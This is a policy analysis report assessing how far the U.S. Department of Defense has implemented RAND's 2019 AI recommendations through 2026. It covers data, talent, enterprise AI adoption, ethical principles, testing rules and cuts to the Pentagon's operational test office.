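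The services got a lighter task than the road map T-2 envisaged. Each military department had 30 days to list at least three projects that would follow the seven leading ones. Each service chief also had to appoint an AI Integration Lead to work with the CDAO. This finally created something like the network of service representatives in RAND's Option 2. However, the leads' main job is to develop AI alongside ways of fighting, while RAND had wanted service offices that also coordinated investment.

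The closest match to T-3 is an order that the CDAO rank certain classified efforts and the projects that follow the seven by speed and impact, and report on them every month. These reports cover a selected group of projects, whereas RAND wanted an annual or biannual review of the whole portfolio to find gaps and move resources.

### Data

DoD has issued a lot of policy on S-3, which calls for treating data as a critical resource. A May 2021 memorandum required DoD components to keep catalogues of their data and make them available across the department. The 2024 charter then made the CDAO responsible for a DoD-wide catalogue. In January 2026 Hegseth again ordered the components to keep these catalogues and to hand over the current versions within 30 days. The repetition suggests that compliance had been patchy. RAND had warned that appointing chief data officers would not be enough without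 a change of culture at every level of the department.

Another memorandum that month restructured Advana around a new War Data Platform. This was meant to standardise and secure access to trusted data, according to *January 9 memoranda set new direction for innovation data and artificial intelligence* (2026). RAND had also warned that DoD could lose control of its data when contractors worked on them. The 2026 strategy addresses part of this problem by requiring AI systems to have documented interfaces, so that other companies can connect to them without the original contractor's help.

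T-7, on offering selected data sets to outside AI researchers, has been followed less closely. In 2020 the House asked DoD to study releasing some of its data. Section 232 of the fiscal 2022 NDAA then authorised a pilot program to let companies and other outside organisations use DoD data repositories to develop AI. This came close to T-7, but the law did not require DoD to run the pilot. The 2026 strategy concentrates on cleared users. That may be more useful to the military, but it does not serve RAND's aim of using harmless data sets to interest researchers with no connection to DoD.

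### Talent

DoD has done more to hire AI specialists than to count them. In December 2023, GAO found that DoD still had not formally defined or identified its AI workforce, a problem RAND had pointed out four years earlier. Without a definition, DoD could not say how many AI workers it had or how many more it needed.

The 2024 charter assigned the CDAO to coordinate the data and AI workforce, working with the personnel chief. It also required the office to keep a group of digital experts with commercial experience. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the whole department to use its special hiring and pay powers, and gave each component 60 days to submit a plan for hiring and developing AI talent.

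These measures should help DoD compete for staff, but RAND's recommendation S-4 was about letting people move in and out of the department. Tarraf and colleagues thought DoD "should neither expect nor necessarily want" AI specialists to stay for a whole career. Special pay does not make it easier to leave and return, and the 2026 strategy addresses this only with a general reference to "novel talent programs".

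### RAND's forecast against 2026

RAND's rule of thumb was that enterprise AI would be in use at scale by about 2024, most mission-support AI between 2024 and 2029, and most operational AI in the 2030s. By late 2026 the order looked right, but RAND had not studied the kind of technology that spread first.

The best evidence on enterprise AI comes from GenAI.mil, a platform that gives DoD staff access to commercial AI models. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* that it had added ChatGPT and Grok to Google's Gemini. The Pentagon's top AI officer said more than 2 million people had used it in one week, Graham (2026) reported in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. That is about two thirds of the eligible staff. Officials described about half a million people as "power users", according to Harper (2026)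 in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward*.

This is plainly use at scale, though about two years later than RAND's date. RAND assumed adequate investment from the start, so the delay does not show that it was wrong about the technology. But RAND did not foresee how AI would spread. With the models of 2019, spreading AI meant building many separate systems on carefully prepared data, whereas general-purpose models let DoD give everyone the same tool at once. It is less clear whether these models have changed the office functions that RAND had in mind, such as personnel management. The 2026 strategy has a separate project for AI agents meant to transform this kind of work, and in January its task was still to write the "playbook".

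Mission-support AI, for which RAND's example was Project Maven, is on schedule. The Maven Smart System now combines intelligence from many sources, and Vincent reported that its use had surged across the military in 2026. DoD's leaders have directed that it become a program of record, a formal acquisition program with its own place in the budget.

Maven also shows that RAND's classes overlap, because the current system supports command and control as well as intelligence analysis. Some AI is therefore already closely involved in combat operations, and RAND had expected a few such systems to arrive early. Most of the newer combat projects were at an earlier stage in January 2026. Swarm Forge, for example, was set up to discover and test new ways of fighting with AI, and Agent Network to experiment with AI agents for battle management.

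When DoD renamed the CDAO in November, the office's head, Cameron Stanley, said the department had "moved beyond experimental prototypes". That is true of GenAI.mil and Maven. DoD's announcements do not show how many combat units use newer AI systems or what share of the possible uses those systems cover, so it is still unclear whether RAND's forecast for operational AI was right.

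## Ethical principles, responsible AI and testing rules

On 24 February 2020, two months after the RAND report came out, DoD adopted five ethical principles for AI. The announcement, the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, defines them roughly as follows:

- Responsible: staff use appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for how DoD develops and uses AI.
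- Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
- Traceable: the relevant staff understand the technology and how DoD developed it, with methods, data sources and documentation that they can audit.
- Reliable: each system has explicit, well-defined uses, and DoD tests its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses throughout its life.
- Governable: DoD can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and can switch off a system that misbehaves.

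The same five words appear in a proposal that the Defense Innovation Board sent to Defense Secretary Mark Esper in October 2019, according to The Diplomat's *US Department of Defense Adopts Artificial Intelligence Ethical Principles* (2020). The board had spent 15 months on the proposal, so it probably began in mid-2018, before the JAIC approached RAND. RAND left ethics out of its study because the board was already working on the subject. Tarraf and colleagues mention the board's proposal in passing, as an example of the limits within which DoD should pursue military AI. The RAND report therefore had no visible influence on the principles.

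Three of DoD's AI ethical principles address problems that RAND raised. "Reliable" is the closest match, since RAND wanted testing to begin in research and continue after engineers retrain a model. "Traceable" fits RAND's finding that DoD often could not trace its own data, which makes it hard to check what a model has learned from. "Governable" fits less well because it commits DoD to detecting faults and switching systems off, and RAND doubted that troops could always do either in combat.

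Dana Deasy, then DoD's chief information officer, said the principles applied to both combat and non-combat uses. DoD had thus promised to test all its AI throughout its service life, shortly after RAND reported that nobody knew how to do this properly.

### Why RAND thought AI was so hard to test

Tarraf and colleagues distinguished verification and validation, which allow designers to trust their own design, from testing and evaluation, which allow managers to judge whether a system meets its requirements and give users a reason to rely on it. DoD already had two formal stages of testing and evaluation. Developmental testing checks technical specifications, and operational testing checks whether a system is effective and suitable in service. RAND worried about difficulties that begin earlier, while researchers are still working on the technology.

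RAND had doubts about mathematical proofs and simulations partly because both can miss problems the designers did not consider, such as dust on a lens. A proof covers every case that the engineers' description of the system allows, but the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of parts, which makes large systems hard to verify. Engineers can run a simulated system through a million scenarios, but the results are reassuring only if the scenarios resemble what the system will meet in service.

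Training data must also be checked, because badly labelled images can produce a faulty model even if the code is perfect. Tarraf and colleagues remarked that it was not yet clear what verifying a data set would involve. Some military systems combine learned models with control software, and each can affect the other. The researchers called verifying such systems "largely uncharted territory".

RAND set three conditions for relying on live monitoring: faults can be caught early, their consequences are manageable, and the system can be switched off. These conditions are hard to meet in battle.

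The RAND report points out that commercial image classifiers need retraining as their data change, and typically assume a cloud connection for this. An Army unit might use such a classifier to find missile launchers in drone video. If the enemy adopted a new kind of camouflage and jamming cut the unit's network link, the classifier would need retraining, but the unit could not reach the cloud to do it.

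The unit may not catch the fault early. An analyst can see on the screen when the classifier mistakes a truck for a launcher, but nothing there shows that it has missed a launcher, so the unit may not learn about the launcher until it fires. Software on the drone might warn that the new images differ from the training data, but it could not show where the missed launchers are.

Whether the consequences of a classifier's error are manageable depends on how people use its output. A miss may slow analysts down if they are also watching the video, but people may die if a commander sends a convoy down a road because the classifier found nothing there.

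The unit can easily switch the classifier off, but it then has more video than its analysts can watch, which is why it wanted a classifier. The usual fix is to retrain the model, which the unit cannot do without its link.

A similar classifier sorting archived photographs in a Pentagon office would meet all three conditions. The case for relying on monitoring is therefore much stronger for enterprise AI than for operational AI, and a company's success with monitoring does not show that it would be adequate for an army.

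### What the later rules require

Under recommendation S-2, on advancing the science and practice of testing, the JAIC would also keep Congress informed. Ideally the science would come first, but DoD was already deploying AI, so Tarraf and colleagues also wanted interim guidelines and best practices. Under T-5, every AI project would have a testing budget, which would also cover any critically needed infrastructure. The researchers called T-5 a "forcing function" that would be fairly simple to introduce and would stop developers from treating testing as an afterthought.

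DoD and Congress have since produced a good deal of policy in this area.

| Measure | What it requires | Whom it binds | Effect on testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 235 of the fiscal 2021 NDAA | An assessment of DoD's ability to buy responsibly developed AI, and a briefing to Congress | Secretary of Defense | No tests required and no money provided |
| Responsible AI memo (2021) and implementation plan (2022) | Action on six tenets, including oversight and verification | DoD offices, but not as a formal instruction | Sets aims and tasks, without a testing budget for each project |
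| Revised directive on autonomy in weapons (January 2023) | Realistic testing and, for some weapons, senior approval before development and again before fielding | The services and other DoD components | Compulsory; programs must find the money |
| Responsible AI Toolkit from the CDAO (November 2023) | Nothing; it offers questions and tools for project teams | Nobody | Advice |
| Operational testing manual for AI and autonomous systems (December 2024) | Operational tests suited to AI | Mainly programs that the operational test office oversees | Compulsory; programs must find the money |
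| Developmental testing guidebook for AI (February 2025) | Nothing; it describes methods for use during development | Nobody | Advice |

Section 235 is the weakest match with RAND's advice because it deals with who advises on a purchase rather than whether the product works. Under the U.S. Congress' *FY2021 NDAA, Division A, Title II, Subtitle C* (2021), the Secretary of Defense had 180 days to find out whether DoD had enough people with ethical, legal and technical expertise in the right jobs, and whether its buyers had to consult them. The Secretary then had to tell Congress about any gaps and the resources needed to fill them, which could have led to money for testing later.

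Another part of the same act comes closer to S-2. Section 232, which moved the JAIC up to report to the Deputy Secretary, also required the Secretary to assign officials responsibility for various stages of AI work, including testing, with at least one official from each military department. RAND had wanted the JAIC to lead and other offices to share the work, and Section 232 at least required DoD to decide who would do what.

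Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks issued the responsible AI memo in 2021. According to the Department of the Air Force, the plan that followed, the "Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway", describes how DoD will integrate AI responsibly under its ethical principles. Hicks explicitly rejected the idea that a single ethical review before purchase or a box to tick before fielding would be enough. RAND had made much the same point about testing, though most engineers would say the same.

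The memo's main weakness is its legal status. In NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), Alissa Czyz, who directed a GAO review of DoD's AI projects, said that people building AI at the Pentagon understood that the tenets were important, but that the tenets came in a memo, not a department instruction. A project manager short of time could easily treat them as optional.

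The weapons directive is more binding, because a program cannot decline its requirements. But it covers only weapons, so it does not apply to an AI tool that analyses intelligence, even if commanders use the results to choose targets. Its scope is also disputed. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) calls the lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means a "critical gap", and favours updating the definitions over replacing them. The definition matters for testing because it helps determine which systems need senior approval.

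None of these measures adopts T-5. The directive and the operational testing manual make some programs pay for tests, but an AI project outside their scope can still receive funding without a budget line for testing. This is a little surprising, since T-5 was among RAND's cheapest recommendations to implement.

The general rules for testing weapons have a related weakness. In December 2025 GAO compared them with four leading practices: involving testers early, testing repeatedly, using digital models of the product, and continually collecting users' feedback. The rules for buying software and for urgent purchases included some of these practices. The rules for major weapons and for the "middle tier", a faster route for prototyping and fielding, mostly omitted them, and those two routes account for most of DoD's weapons spending.

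RAND had suggested that the software route looked most suitable for AI, because developers build AI in repeated cycles of training and use. An AI program that DoD buys as software comes under the better rules, while a similar program inside a new missile may come under the worse ones, even though its failure would be more dangerous. DoD agreed with GAO's recommendation that testers should have a say in planning purchases, but in March 2026 it was still planning to revise the policies.

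### A new meaning for responsible AI

In the responsible AI section of his January 2026 AI strategy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promises to replace "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism". Defense One (2026) reported that the strategy bars DoD from using models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers. It also requires an "any lawful use" clause in DoD's contracts for AI services, apparently so that suppliers cannot impose restrictions stricter than the law.

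Neither change has much to do with RAND's concerns, since a model free of ideological tuning can still miss the missile launcher. The redefinition relates mainly to the "equitable" principle, and DoD does not seem to have withdrawn the older framework. In October 2026 GAO was still assessing projects against the 2021 tenets, and DoD accepted its recommendations.

Hegseth's case for speed is a more direct challenge to RAND. In a speech at SpaceX in January, he said military AI would be a race, and that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". NPR noted that AI researchers and international organisations have long argued the opposite for weapons, saying unpredictable systems could endanger soldiers and civilians and cause wars to escalate quickly.

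Hegseth's argument is reasonable for office software, where mistakes usually do little harm and a delay affects many people, but it is much weaker for combat systems. RAND did not ask DoD to wait for perfect tests, and it treated users' lack of trust in AI as a valid concern because the technology was fragile and hard to verify. Testing is partly a way of getting people to adopt AI, since DoD gains little from fielding a system quickly if it fails soldiers and they stop using it.

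### Cuts to the operational test office

DoD's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation runs a small office that oversees the testing of major weapons and reports to both the Secretary and Congress. RAND had named the office as one of the JAIC's partners for S-2. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, explains in *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* that operational tests are designed to show whether a weapon will be useful in combat, not just whether it meets its specifications.

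On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing office to shrink from 94 people, 82 of them civilians, to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. According to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025), an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. MeriTalk's *DoD Downsizing Operational Test and Evaluation Office* reported that Hegseth expected to save more than $300 million a year.

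Democrats in Congress objected that DoD had not studied the consequences of cutting the Pentagon's test office. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross called the cuts "dangerous" in October 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Pressed by Democrats Over Cuts to Pentagon Test Office* (2025). In the fiscal 2026 NDAA, Congress required the Secretary to request enough money for the office to do its job. A letter to Hegseth that Senator Warren's office (2026) released in August asked for the analysis behind the cuts, the source of the $300 million figure, and whether DoD had taken account of test cuts in the services. Such cuts would make it harder to argue that the central office is redundant.

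GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) largely supports the critics. The reorganisation streamlined some processes, but the remaining staff had more programs to cover, sometimes in fields they did not know well. The end of a support contract disrupted their access to test data for about two months, and they lost secure rooms they needed for classified work. Staff told GAO that all this increased the risk of DoD delivering weapons with undocumented shortfalls.

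The number of civilian posts has partly recovered. The letter from Senator Warren's office describes a fall from 126 to 30, but the posts in GAO's staffing table total 89 in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026, still only about half the May total. The office also lost its senior civilian deputy directors, whose rank had put it on a more equal footing with the military leaders of weapons programs.

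The office's oversight list shrank from 265 programs in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, though GAO found several reasons for the drop. Only 15 of about 110 middle-tier efforts were on the list in February 2026, and some staff feared that the services might use the middle tier to avoid certain tests. The middle tier exists for rapid prototyping, so it is an obvious route for new combat AI.

The effect on AI in particular is harder to measure. GAO's table sorts staff by fields such as air or naval warfare, so it does not show how many worked on AI, and the totals do not show how many of the dropped programs use AI. But the 2024 manual on testing AI depends on this office for much of its effect, and the office now has fewer people to apply it and covers fewer programs.

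### How far testing has come

The best recent evidence on practice is a GAO audit published on 14 October 2026. GAO surveyed ten officials, each working on a different AI project. The projects included tools to identify targets and process surveillance. Most had taken at least first steps towards the 2021 tenets, NPR reported. But four officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

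Six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in the field. A team that tests properly should find risks, so this is not necessarily a bad sign. The answers about monitoring are more worrying, because RAND thought monitoring would often be inadequate in combat, and in three of these ten cases the official could not say whether it would happen at all. However, ten projects are a small sample of the more than 300 under way, and some were at an early stage.

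The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division, which helps teach project staff about the guidelines, had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and DoD was unlikely to fill the rest. GAO recommended that DoD address the understaffing and define more clearly the duties and meeting schedule of the body that oversees responsible AI. DoD agreed, but had done neither by 22 October.

Civilian agencies have some of the same problems, as RAND had pointed out. GAO interviewed officials at five agencies, including DoD, and listed early testing and continuous evaluation among the main difficulties in buying AI.

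DoD has many more rules and tools for testing AI than it had when RAND judged the state of the art "nowhere close" to ensuring safety. But RAND was judging the methods, and having more rules does not show that the methods work. GAO's audits examine staffing, policy and practice, not the science of verification, so they give no reason to think that DoD can now ensure the safety of AI in combat.

General-purpose models have made testing harder in one respect. The "reliable" principle assumes that every system has explicit, well-defined uses. Testers can show a launcher detector thousands of pictures of launchers, but they cannot list everything that two million people might ask a model on GenAI.mil. This may be tolerable for routine office work, where staff can usually correct a bad answer, but it would be a serious problem if DoD used the same kind of model to help direct a battle.

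The operational test office's annual reports would be a natural source of evidence on particular weapons, but according to Senator Warren's office, all the unclassified ones had disappeared from the test office's website by 31 July 2026.
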